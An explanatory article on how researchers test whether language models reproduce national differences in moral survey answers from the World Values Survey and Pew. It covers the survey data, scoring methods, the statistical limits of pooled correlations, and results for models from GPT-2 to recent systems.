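# Whether language models reproduce differences between countries on moral survey questions

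## The survey questions and how they are put to a language model

International surveys ask people whether acts such as divorce, abortion or cheating on taxes can ever be justified. Countries' average answers differ widely on some acts and only slightly on others. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text, much of it in English. Researchers put the survey questions to these models and compare the output with people's answers in each country to see whether a model reproduces the differences between countries or only the general pattern of which acts people tend to accept.

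One question in the World Values Survey is how far divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Of the 1,528 people asked in Germany in 2017 and 2018, about 40% chose 10 and about 6% chose 1. Of the 1,313 people who answered in Malaysia in 2018, 3% chose 10, 17% chose 1, and the most common answer was 6. The counts come from the online catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, in *World Values Survey* (2023) for Germany and *World Values Survey* (2024) for Malaysia.

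Suppose a researcher has a language model rate divorce as people in Germany see it, and then as people in Malaysia see it. If the model matches the survey, its rating for Germany should be higher, and the gap between its two ratings should be about as wide as the gap between the two sets of respondents. Questions about stealing should produce much smaller gaps between most pairs of countries. A model can get one of these right and another wrong, which is one reason researchers disagree about the results.

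### The two surveys

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the World Values Survey in 1981, and its national teams now go into the field about every five years. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, contains a block of 19 questions, numbered Q177 to Q195, that share the ten-point scale. Each of them is a justifiability item, and the act that it asks about is the issue. The 19 issues are:

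- money and rules: claiming government benefits without entitlement, avoiding a fare on public transport, stealing property, cheating on taxes, accepting a bribe
- sex and marriage: homosexuality, prostitution, divorce, sex before marriage, casual sex
- life and death: abortion, suicide, euthanasia, the death penalty
- violence: a man beating his wife, parents beating children, violence against other people, terrorism, political violence

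The World Values Survey required an effective sample of at least 1,200 adults in most countries. The minimum was 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people and 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and the United States. Only Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples than required. National teams had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Most interviews were face to face. Version 5 of the data covers 64 countries and territories, but most language model studies report 55.

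Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, included a shorter list of moral questions in its 2013 Global Attitudes survey. Its *What's morally acceptable?* lists eight issues: extramarital affairs, gambling, homosexuality, abortion, sex between unmarried adults, drinking alcohol, divorce and the use of contraceptives. Four of these overlap with the World Values Survey. Respondents called each act morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, rather than rating it on a scale. The World Values Survey has no equivalent of the "not a moral issue" answer.

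Several studies of language models misdescribe the Pew data. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, wrote that Pew surveyed 100 people in each country and asked the questions in English. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) repeated both claims in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) repeated the figure of 100 in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*.

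Pew Research Center's *Spring 2013 Survey* (2013) reports 37,653 respondents in 39 countries, or about 965 in each. Pew Research Center's *Survey Methods* (2014) describes the samples in 24 countries surveyed during the same weeks, which range from 792 people in El Salvador to 1,201 in Pakistan. Interviewers spoke Arabic in Egypt, Bahasa Indonesian in Indonesia, and Wolof or French in Senegal. English was one of several interview languages in six of the 24 countries (Ghana, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda), and no country used only English.

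The mistake probably doesn't affect the studies' results, since Pew's published data contain the full samples, but it does affect how readers interpret them. With about 1,000 respondents, most of Pew's margins of error are between four and five percentage points. With 100, they would be ten points or more, and much of the difference between two countries could be noise. Also, when a model receives the question in English, the wording differs from what a respondent in Cairo or Jakarta heard.

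The number of countries is also unclear. Pew's summary of the moral questions refers to 40, and BusinessTech's *Morality in SA vs the world* (2014) gives 40,117 respondents. The fortieth country is probably India. Its figures come from a separate survey in the winter of 2013–14, according to Pew's report on a new round of the questions, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026).

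### From answers to national averages

To compare people with a model, researchers reduce each country's answers on an issue to one number, the national average. They rescale it so that -1 stands for "never justifiable" and +1 for "always justifiable". If *m* is the mean answer on the ten-point scale, then

national average = 2 × (*m* − 1) / 9 − 1

In Germany, 1,503 people gave a usable answer on divorce, with a mean of 7.40. Subtracting 1 gives 6.40, multiplying by 2/9 gives 1.42, and subtracting 1 again gives +0.42. The same steps convert the Malaysian mean of 4.64 to -0.19. These means are unweighted and exclude missing answers. Some studies treat missing answers differently, so published values may differ slightly.

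Pew's three answers need another rule. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues counted "acceptable" as +1, "unacceptable" as -1 and everything else as 0, then took the mean, which equals the share of people who accept the act minus the share who reject it. For example, in Pew's new round, with fieldwork in 2025, 59% of people in Germany called divorce acceptable and 5% unacceptable, for a score of +0.54. In Nigeria the shares were 14% and 55%, for a score of -0.41 (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026).

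Counting "not a moral issue" as zero can make a country with fewer objectors score as less accepting. In the same data, the United States scores +0.08 on divorce and Kenya +0.16, although 23% of Americans object to divorce and 30% of Kenyans do. Answers of "not a moral issue" pull the average towards zero, and 45% of Americans gave that answer, against 22% of Kenyans. It is at least debatable whether a person who sees no moral question in divorce stands halfway between approval and disapproval. A model that has to produce a number between -1 and +1 cannot give that answer separately from zero.

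The averages form a table with a row for each country and a column for each issue. For the World Values Survey, 55 countries and 19 issues make 1,045 cells, and Ramezani and Xu had averages for 1,028 of them. Their Pew table has 312 cells, which matches 39 countries and eight issues, although they refer to 40 countries. Most studies treat such a table as the truth about moral opinion in each country.

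The survey figures are a rough standard for judging a model. A single number for each country and question hides disagreement within the country. German answers on divorce cluster at 10, with a smaller peak at 5, while Malaysian answers spread over the lower and middle part of the scale. Opinions also change. Pew surveyed 22 countries in both 2013 and 2025, and in half of them fewer people called divorce wrong in the later round. The share in Kenya fell from 59% to 30%, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%, mostly because of a change among women. The model studies use the 2013 figures, so a model that correctly described Kenyan opinion in 2025 would look wrong.

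### Which issues divide countries

In the table, the national averages lie much further apart on some issues than on others. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues measured this spread by the variance, the average squared distance of the national averages from their mean. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the averages.

| Survey | Issue | Variance | Standard deviation |
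|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Sex before marriage | 0.219 | 0.47 |
| | Homosexuality | 0.209 | 0.46 |
| | Euthanasia | 0.126 | 0.35 |
| | Divorce | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| | Casual sex | 0.122 | 0.35 |
| | A man beating his wife | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| | Violence against other people | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| | Stealing property | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Pew 2013 | Sex between unmarried adults | 0.268 | 0.52 |
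| | Homosexuality | 0.216 | 0.46 |
| | Drinking alcohol | 0.157 | 0.40 |
| | Abortion | 0.130 | 0.36 |
| | Gambling | 0.097 | 0.31 |
| | Using contraceptives | 0.086 | 0.29 |
| | Married people having an affair | 0.021 | 0.14 |

In the World Values Survey, the variance for sex before marriage is more than fourteen times the variance for stealing. Divorce is also a divisive issue. Its mean over all countries is -0.15, so Malaysia, at -0.19, is close to average, while Germany stands out.

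In Pew's 2013 survey, 94% of Pakistanis called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable, compared with 21% of Japanese. The median share across countries that called affairs unacceptable was 78%, and France, at 47%, was the only country where fewer than half did. Countries also came fairly close to agreeing that using contraceptives is fine. The median share that objected was 14%, though half or more objected in Pakistan, Nigeria and Ghana.

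The pattern still largely held in 2025. Evans and colleagues report that the share of respondents calling homosexuality unacceptable ranged from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria. The range for affairs was much narrower, from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia and Turkey.

The variances in the two halves of the table are not closely comparable. The average variance across issues is 0.138 for Pew and 0.075 for the World Values Survey. Part of the reason must be the choice of issues, since Pew asked about sex, alcohol and gambling but not theft, bribery or violence. The coding may also contribute, because a Pew respondent who mildly disapproves counts as -1, while the same person could choose a 3 or a 4 on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale.

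Some survey questions are much better than others for testing whether a model knows how countries differ. Nearly every country condemns stealing, so a model can correctly predict that Malaysia does too without knowing anything about Malaysia. Countries differ mainly on sex, marriage, alcohol, and the beginning and end of life, so the test has to rely on questions about those issues.

### Three ways of asking a model

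The questions a researcher can ask a model depend on how developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. A base model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a survey question with another survey question. Alignment training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on judgements by people or other models about which of two responses is better. An assistant such as GPT-4o normally replies to the question, but its replies on contested subjects may also reflect the raters' preferences.

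**The log-probability score** works without any reply. Ramezani and Xu developed it for models of the GPT type. They write the same sentence with two opposite endings:

- In Malaysia getting a divorce is always justifiable
- In Malaysia getting a divorce is never justifiable

They then look up the probability that the model assigns to the last token of each sentence, given everything before it, and take the difference of the logarithms:

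score = log P(last token of the positive sentence | the tokens before it) − log P(last token of the negative sentence | the tokens before it)

A positive score means that the model gives the approving ending a higher probability. So that the result depends less on any one wording, the score is averaged over five pairs of endings: always justifiable / never justifiable, morally good / morally bad, right / wrong, ethically right / ethically wrong, and ethical / unethical. If a model gave "right" a probability of 0.02 and "wrong" a probability of 0.01, that pair would contribute the natural logarithm of 2, about +0.69. With the probabilities swapped, it would contribute about -0.69.

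This formula works poorly for the first pair. Both sentences end in "justifiable", so the formula compares how predictable that word is after "always" with how predictable it is after "never". It leaves out how likely the model is to write "always" rather than "never". Both studies by Mohammadi and colleagues describe a version that uses the probability of the whole statement, which includes that likelihood. They also add a second sentence frame, "People in Malaysia believe…", and average over the two.

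Whatever the version, the raw score has no fixed scale. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues stretch it to fit the survey's range. With *d* for the raw score of one country on one issue, and *min* and *max* for the lowest and highest raw scores that the model produces anywhere in the table, the rescaled score is

2 × (*d* − *min*) / (*max* − *min*) − 1

The lowest cell therefore always becomes -1 and the highest +1, even if the model scores them nearly the same. Rescaling keeps the scores in order, but their distances from zero and from each other depend on those two extreme cells, so a model's +0.4 is not the same quantity as a country's +0.4.

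**The direct rating** is a simpler method, in which the researcher tells the model to rate an act on a scale and reply with a number. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues used it for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini because they could not get the probabilities they needed through OpenAI's interface. Their scale ran from -1 (always wrong) to +1 (always justifiable). They analysed these ratings separately from the log-probability scores and warned against comparing the two directly. So when an assistant outperforms an older model in such a study, the two may have been questioned in different ways.

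A direct rating can yield a national figure only with a country prompt, a question that names the country and asks how people there see the act. In an early, related method, Ramezani and Xu asked GPT-3 a multiple-choice question about whether people in a given country believe that the act is always justifiable, something in between, or never justifiable. They asked five times for each country and issue and averaged the answers. Pew asked respondents what they personally believe, whereas the model has to estimate what a whole population believes, which is closer to a question of fact.

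**The own-voice answer** is the model's answer when it is asked the survey question as a respondent would be, with no country or nationality mentioned. Ramezani and Xu did something close to this when they removed the country from their sentences and scored "getting a divorce is always justifiable" against its opposite. In English, this gives one number per issue, the same for Germany as for Malaysia, so it can match the national averages only to the extent that countries agree.

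When a model answers in its own voice, researchers can look for differences between countries by changing the language of the question, using German for Germany and Malay for Malaysia, for example. Arora and colleagues probed multilingual models in 13 languages in 2022 and, according to Ramezani and Xu, found no correlation between the models' responses and the values of the countries where people speak those languages. Language is also an imprecise proxy for country. Pew's interviewers used Spanish in Argentina, Bolivia, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Venezuela, and they used Malay, Mandarin and English in Malaysia.

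## What agreement with national averages can and cannot show

Researchers can compare a model's score for each country and issue with the corresponding survey score. Most studies summarize this comparison with a Pearson correlation, *r*, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and -1 when one falls exactly in proportion as the other rises. Ramezani and Xu computed a pooled correlation, meaning a single correlation over all 1,028 country-issue pairs.

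A pooled correlation is hard to interpret because a model can achieve it in different ways. A model that has learned only that people condemn theft more than divorce will show a positive correlation, even if it cannot distinguish moral views in Germany from those in Malaysia.

### Four things a model could get right

| What the model gets right | Statistic that tests it | What the statistic misses |
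|---|---|---|
| Issue ranking | Correlation over issues, within one country | Whether the model distinguishes countries at all |
| Country ordering | Correlation over countries, within one issue | Differences in the right order but much too small |
| Spread | Standard deviation of the model's scores across countries, divided by that of the national averages | Countries in the wrong order |
| Which issues are most divisive | Correlation over issues between the model's spread and the survey's spread | Countries in the wrong order, and equal shrinking on every issue |

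A correlation within one country can test only how well a model ranks the issues. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 imitate the 2,012 people whom the World Values Survey interviewed in Singapore, on questions that included the 19 justifiability items. They found the model's averages moderately faithful, but a model that gave Singapore the world average on every issue might have done fairly well too. They also found that the model understated the variance between individual Singaporeans, which is separate from the spread between countries.

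Adding countries doesn't help show whether a model reproduces the differences between them if the correlation is still calculated across questions. *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology* (2024) used 209 World Values Survey questions from 55 countries and correlated the mean scores of models and people across the questions. A high correlation means that a model leans towards the same answers as people do, question by question.

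A correlation ignores scale, so the spread between countries needs its own statistic. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, divided the standard deviation of a model's country positions by the standard deviation of the surveyed positions. A ratio of 1 means the model separates countries as widely as the survey does. The ratios for four recent models ranged from 0.65 to 1.09. These positions were on two broad axes built from ten survey indicators. Only two of the indicators, abortion and homosexuality, are justifiability items, so the ratios don't show whether a model shrinks the differences on divorce. The ratio also requires the model and the survey to use the same unit, so it can't be used with log-probability scores. Daryani and colleagues met this requirement by having the models estimate the share of a population choosing each answer.

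The test of divisive issues has few data points, one for each issue. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must reach about 0.46 across the World Values Survey's 19 issues and about 0.71 across Pew's eight. Mohammadi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 for GPT-2 Large on the Pew issues, which is too low to rule out chance.

None of the four statistics detects a model that is too permissive about everything, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all four unchanged.

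### Splitting the variance

National averages vary because people accept some issues more than others and because countries differ on each issue. Let *B* be the variance of the issue means, where an issue's mean is its average across all countries. Let *W* be the variance between countries within an issue, averaged over the issues. If every country has an average for every issue, the variance of all the national averages is *B* + *W*.

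Now take a predictor that gives every country the issue mean. Its variance is *B*. Its covariance with the survey is also *B*, because the countries' deviations from the issue mean cancel out within each issue. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

r = B / √(B × (B + W)) = √(B / (B + W))

The issue-only baseline is the highest pooled correlation a predictor can reach if it gives every country the same score on each issue. Such a predictor will score lower if it gets the issue means partly wrong. For example, if its issue scores correlate with the true issue means at 0.5, its pooled correlation is half the baseline. A result above the baseline therefore proves that a model captures some differences between countries, but a model can capture such differences and still score below the baseline if its issue means are wrong.

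A second predictor knows every national average but moves it towards the issue mean, so that only a fraction *k* of each difference is left:

prediction = issue mean + k × (national average − issue mean)

The variance of these predictions is *B* + *k*²*W*, and their covariance with the survey is *B* + *kW*. The correlation is

r = (B + kW) / √((B + k²W) × (B + W))

With *k* = 0 this reduces to the issue-only baseline, and with *k* = 1 it equals 1. It rises quickly at first as *k* increases from 0, so strong compression can go unnoticed.

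Two invented countries and three issues are enough to see this.

| | Stealing | Divorce | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | -0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Country Y | -0.9 | -0.4 | -0.8 |
| Issue mean | -0.9 | -0.1 | -0.2 |

The issue means average -0.4, and their variance, *B*, is 0.127. The countries have the same score on stealing, but they are 0.3 above or below the issue's mean on divorce and 0.6 above or below it on homosexuality. The variances within the issues are therefore 0, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average, *W*, is 0.15.

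A predictor that gives both countries the mean score on each issue gets r = 0.68. A predictor that orders the countries correctly but gives only a quarter of the true difference between them gets r = 0.85, which most readers would take for close agreement. On homosexuality, this second predictor puts X at -0.05 and Y at -0.35, a gap of 0.3, while the real gap is 1.2.

The pooled correlation can be positive even when the model reverses the differences between countries. If a predictor rates Y as slightly more accepting than X on divorce and homosexuality (*k* = -0.25), its correlation is still r = 0.46, because its issue means are correct.

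Correlations within each country can also mislead. The predictor that gives both countries the issue means correlates at 0.97 with X and at 0.74 with Y, because the issue means resemble X's answers more. A researcher who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the model has learned more about X, although it treats the two countries identically. Ramezani and Xu found higher correlations for rich Western countries than for others. Some of that gap could arise in this way, but it may also be that a model has learned less about the other countries.

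### What the World Values Survey figures allow

For the real survey, *W* is 0.075, the average variance given earlier. Mohammadi and colleagues also report a mean of -0.576 over all 19 issues. For the five most divisive issues, they report means of -0.150 for divorce, -0.244 for sex before marriage, -0.396 for homosexuality, -0.430 for euthanasia and -0.452 for casual sex.

These figures limit *B* but don't determine it. The other 14 issue means must average -0.662. If all 14 equaled -0.662, *B* would be 0.0245, its smallest possible value. If they were instead as far apart as possible between -1 and -0.15, *B* would be 0.143. This range assumes that divorce is the most accepted of the 19 issues.

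| *B* | Issue-only baseline | r with a quarter of the true differences | r with half of the true differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0245 (smallest possible) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 (an illustration) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.143 (largest possible) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Even without the five published means, the baseline could not exceed about 0.84 as long as every issue mean lay between -1 and -0.15.

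Some recent models reach a pooled correlation of 0.90. No predictor that uses only the issue can reach this, so these models must capture some differences between countries. But solving the formula for *k* gives values between 0.25 and 0.39, depending on *B*. A model could reach 0.90 with every country in the right order and differences only a quarter to two-fifths of their real size. Another could reach it with differences of the right size and some random errors, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these a model has done. Because correlation ignores scale, *k* measures the differences between countries relative to the differences between issues. If a model shrinks both, its countries may be even closer together than *k* suggests.

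The value of *W* is approximate. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced missing answers with zero before averaging, reasoning that zeros would not influence the averages. But the scale starts at 1, which means "never justifiable", so a zero counts as an even harsher answer. If 10% of a country's respondents gave no answer and the rest averaged 5, the country's mean would fall to 4.5, a drop of 0.11 after rescaling. People probably skip questions about sex more often in some countries than in others, which would distort the differences that *W* measures.

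### Testing a model without the country

The issue-only baseline describes an ideal predictor that uses only the issue. Ramezani and Xu also tested particular models with prompts that named no country. Comparing those results with the results from prompts that did name one shows how much the country's name added.

| Model and method | World Values Survey, no country | World Values Survey, country named | Pew 2013, no country | Pew 2013, country named |
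|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, log-probability score | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.157 | 0.468 |
| GPT-3, log-probability score | 0.346 | 0.411 | 0.340 | 0.503 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.330 | 0.352 | 0.391 | 0.657 |

On the World Values Survey, naming the country raised GPT-3's correlation only a little, to 0.411, and slightly lowered GPT-2 Large's. GPT-3 therefore achieved most of that correlation without being told the country. The gains on the Pew questions were much larger. One likely reason is that countries differ more on Pew's issues, so knowledge of countries has a larger effect on the pooled correlation.

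The gain from naming a country is an imperfect measure of knowledge about countries, because adding words such as "In Malaysia" may itself change how the model ranks the issues. Still, the matching no-country figure is the information a reader most needs alongside a pooled correlation.

Daryani and colleagues included the same kind of control in their study of recent models. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's surveyed position. When it named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. Placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average distance of 0.40, so these models used the country's name. At least for the two broad axes, this is much stronger evidence of knowledge about countries than a pooled correlation of similar strength would be.

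### Correlations within single issues

The most direct way to test country ordering is to check, one issue at a time, whether the countries that the model rates higher are the more accepting ones in the survey. Few studies report this. Arora and colleagues computed rank correlations for individual questions in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022). They chose this measure, which compares only the order of the countries, because they were interested in relative differences rather than exact values.

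Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024) provide the clearest results in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*. In October 2023 they asked GPT-4 to estimate the average answer in 63 countries on 18 issues, using the survey's scale from 1 to 10. Their survey averages combined data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, the European Values Study. The 18 issues are all those on the World Values Survey's list except terrorism.

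They standardised the survey's and GPT-4's scores separately within each issue before computing a correlation. Every issue then has the same mean, so *B* is zero and a model can't raise its correlation by rating divorce as more acceptable than theft. The correlation across 1,116 country-issue pairs was 0.47. The correlations for the 18 individual issues averaged 0.48 but ranged from 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport to 0.90 for homosexuality.

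GPT-4's 0.47 isn't comparable with the 0.41 that Ramezani and Xu reported for GPT-3, because much of GPT-3's score probably came from the issue ranking and none of GPT-4's did. In the illustration with *B* = 0.05, a predictor that ranked the countries backwards on every issue, with differences a quarter of their true size, would still get a pooled correlation of 0.38, but it would get -1 after standardising.

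However, standardising gives every issue the same spread, in the model as well as in the survey, so the method can't show whether the model compresses the differences between countries. GPT-4's 0.90 on homosexuality means it ordered the countries very well, but the gaps between them could be any size. Standardising also gives fare-dodging as much weight as homosexuality. An error in ordering the countries matters less on an issue like stealing, where national averages have a standard deviation of only 0.12, than on one where they are spread four times as widely.

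### Knowing only which countries are permissive

A model might adjust its answers on every issue based only on which countries are more permissive in general. This would place it between a predictor that ignores countries and one that has every national average.

In the example above, Country X averages -0.1 over the three issues and Country Y averages -0.7. A predictor that adds 0.3 to every issue mean for X and subtracts 0.3 for Y is exactly right for both countries on divorce. But it predicts only half the true gap on homosexuality, and it predicts a gap of 0.6 on stealing, where the countries agree. Its pooled correlation is still 0.88, higher than that of the predictor that puts every country in the right order but predicts only a quarter of the true differences.

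GPT-4 seems to have worked in a similar way. Strimling and colleagues used factor analysis, which identifies a few dimensions along which many variables move together. In the survey, two dimensions accounted for 78% of the variation. One covered eight issues of sex, marriage, life and death, including abortion, divorce and homosexuality, and the other mainly covered violence and dishonesty. In GPT-4's estimates, a single dimension accounted for 78% of the variation.

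To identify that dimension, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate each country from 0 (conservative) to 100 (extremely liberal). These ratings correlated at 0.84 with the countries' survey averages over the eight issues of sex, marriage, life and death. GPT-4's estimates for the issues themselves correlated about as well, at 0.85, so a single rating for each country could account for nearly all of the model's agreement with the surveys.

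This is still real knowledge, because acceptance of homosexuality, divorce, abortion and suicide tends to go together across societies. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports a consistency of 0.92 for these four issues, on a measure that normally runs from 0 to 1. A model that has learned where a country stands on one of them can predict its position on the others fairly well.

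The same shortcut fails on violence and dishonesty. GPT-4 estimated that liberal countries were much less accepting of these acts than conservative ones. Its country averages for the two groups of issues correlated at -0.86, whereas in the survey the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant. Among low-income countries, GPT-4's estimates on violence and dishonesty correlated with the survey at -0.16. (The paper's abstract omits the minus sign.) In the survey, these issues form a separate dimension, which GPT-4's estimates largely did not reproduce.

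A pooled correlation hides most of this failure because the differences between countries are concentrated in a few issues. The five most divisive issues in the World Values Survey account for 56% of the total variance within issues. With *B* = 0.05 again, a predictor that got those five exactly right but gave every country the same answer on the other 14 would have a pooled correlation of 0.86.

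Geography is another shortcut, since neighbouring countries often have similar values. Ramezani and Xu found that the averages of European and North American countries correlate at 0.938, so a model could do well on Europe by reusing what it has learned about North America. *The Culture Within* (2026) measures how much geography alone explains. It compares 43 countries in pairs to test whether countries that a model represents similarly internally also gave similar answers in the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. Physical distance alone reached 0.25, and knowing only whether two countries are in different world regions reached 0.28, the same as the lowest correlation for the models.

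## The case that models know how countries differ

People often write about what other countries permit and condemn, and language models learn from that writing. On the most favourable view, a model learns a good deal from it about moral opinion in countries such as Germany or Malaysia, and a low correlation with the surveys mostly reflects a weak model or a poorly worded question. If so, agreement with the surveys should rise as models improve and as researchers ask them more directly what people in a country think.

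### Evidence from current models

The best results so far come from Daryani and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 40 countries. They asked every question ten times and averaged the replies. Naming a country brought each model's answers much closer to that country's position in the survey on two broad axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with tolerance and quality of life.

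The models' answers about a country are somewhat out of date. For the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed, the researchers looked for the survey wave that best matched each model's answer. On average, that wave was 4.5 years older than the country's latest wave for Gemini and 7 years older for Claude. This lag is unsurprising because the models learned from text written over many years. It also makes it less likely that they were just reproducing the latest results.

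However, a model could produce this agreement from just two numbers per country, so the agreement doesn't show that it knows what Kenyans think about divorce in particular.

*The Culture Within* also reports a link between models' internal representations of countries and those countries' survey answers. In three open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, which received little more than a country's name, correlations of 0.23 to 0.44 remained after the researchers removed the influence of geographic distance. The models therefore hold some information related to national values before anyone asks them to rate an act. That information may be indirect, since a model could represent Jordan and Egypt alike because both are mostly Muslim and Arabic-speaking, without representing which acts people there accept.

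Results on everyday behaviour are much weaker. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares model estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average ratings. For a given behaviour in a given situation, the correlation across societies between estimates and ratings averaged 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. Correcting for noise raised this range to 0.26–0.40.

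Most of the respondents were students. To check whether the models had described the wrong population, the researchers also asked GPT-5 about university students specifically. The average correlation between its estimates and the students' own ratings was 0.30, against 0.28 for the general question.

The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people named vulgarity, rather than thoughtlessness or lack of sense, as the likely objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss national differences in vulgarity more explicitly in writing. The same explanation would fit GPT-4's results on the justifiability items, where it ranked countries very accurately on homosexuality but with almost no accuracy on fare-dodging. Journalists regularly report on attitudes to homosexuality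 around the world but rarely compare countries' attitudes to fare-dodging. The favourable view is therefore most convincing for subjects that people discuss country by country, which include most of the issues that divide countries in the surveys.

### What GPT-3 already picked up

Ramezani and Xu tested far weaker models in 2023. They used three sizes of GPT-2, with 117 million to 774 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and GPT-3, with 175 billion. They also used Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. GPT-2 had learned almost entirely from English text, and about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in other languages.

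With no country named, the models' scores agreed well with English speakers' ratings of 100 acts, most of them less contested than the survey issues. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. The 1,028 country-issue pairs from the World Values Survey were much harder. Squaring GPT-3's correlations from the previous section gives the share of the variation in the national averages that a straight-line relation with its scores can account for, which makes the effect of naming the country easier to see:

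| GPT-3 | World Values Survey, no country | World Values Survey, country named | Pew 2013, no country | Pew 2013, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability score | 12% | 17% | 12% | 25% |
| Multiple choice | 11% | 12% | 15% | 43% |

On Pew's questions, naming the country more than doubled the share with one method and nearly tripled it with the other. This is hard to explain unless GPT-3 had learned something about countries.

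The gain on the World Values Survey was much smaller. The narrower differences between countries there may be only part of the reason, since errors on the less divisive issues may also have hidden some knowledge of how countries differ. Ten of the survey's 19 issues concern dishonesty or violence, and on several of these the national averages are close together. If naming a poor country makes a model rate violence as more acceptable there, the correlation falls, which can offset a gain on divorce or homosexuality. GPT-3 made errors of this kind. Pew's list has no questions about violence, so the same errors couldn't lower the score there.

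Ramezani and Xu tested whether the Pew result arose because GPT-3 had memorized Pew's published findings. The model could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, so the page was probably in its training data. But the country scores it generated were wrong, and so was the resulting order of the countries.

GPT-3 was therefore not reproducing a memorised table, but it and every later model may have benefited from articles about the survey. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. A model that learned from a news report that most Pakistanis reject sex before marriage has still learned a fact about Pakistan. But if a model matches survey results because it learned from published polls, the match gives little assurance that it is accurate about countries where these questions have not been polled.

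### Better models or better questions

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues repeated the exercise with 20 models. Many of the small and older ones had correlations near or below zero. On the World Values Survey, the correlation was 0.007 for GPT-2 Large and -0.408 for a version of Qwen with 500 million parameters. GPT-4o reached 0.504 on that survey and 0.618 on Pew, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.472 and 0.678.

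Size alone can't explain the improvement. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, had correlations of -0.329 on the World Values Survey and -0.602 on Pew, while Gemma, with 9 billion, reached 0.440 and 0.573. A model with no information about how countries differ should score close to zero, so a correlation of -0.602 over 312 pairs suggests that the log-probability score was picking up something other than moral opinion, such as how common certain phrases are. Supporters of the favourable view can reasonably blame such results on the method rather than the model. But they can't credit GPT-4o's lead entirely to its being newer, because it gave direct ratings and the open models did not.

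To compare the two methods fairly, researchers need to use both on the same models. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, did this with 20 models released up to early 2025. For the direct rating they wrote a prompt with three steps. The model first recalls the main social norms about the act in the named country, then reasons about whether people in that culture find it acceptable, and finally gives a score from -1 to +1. They ran the prompt five times for each country and issue and averaged the scores. These are the pooled correlations for eight of the models:

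| Model | World Values Survey, log-probability score | World Values Survey, direct rating | Pew 2013, log-probability score | Pew 2013, direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.821 | 0.903 | 0.765 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.880 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.778 | 0.886 | 0.783 | 0.862 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.724 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.661 | 0.750 | 0.591 | 0.879 |
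| GPT-3.5 | 0.595 | 0.704 | 0.586 | 0.668 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.599 | 0.696 | 0.549 | 0.872 |
| o1-mini | 0.580 | 0.666 | 0.568 | 0.839 |

For all 20 models, direct ratings agreed better with the surveys than log-probability scores did. The average gain was 0.098 on the World Values Survey and 0.168 on Pew. Some companies don't release their models' probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from 20 one-token samples, which could have made the log-probability scores look worse than they should. But open models with exact probabilities, such as Llama and Qwen, gained about as much on the World Values Survey as the others.

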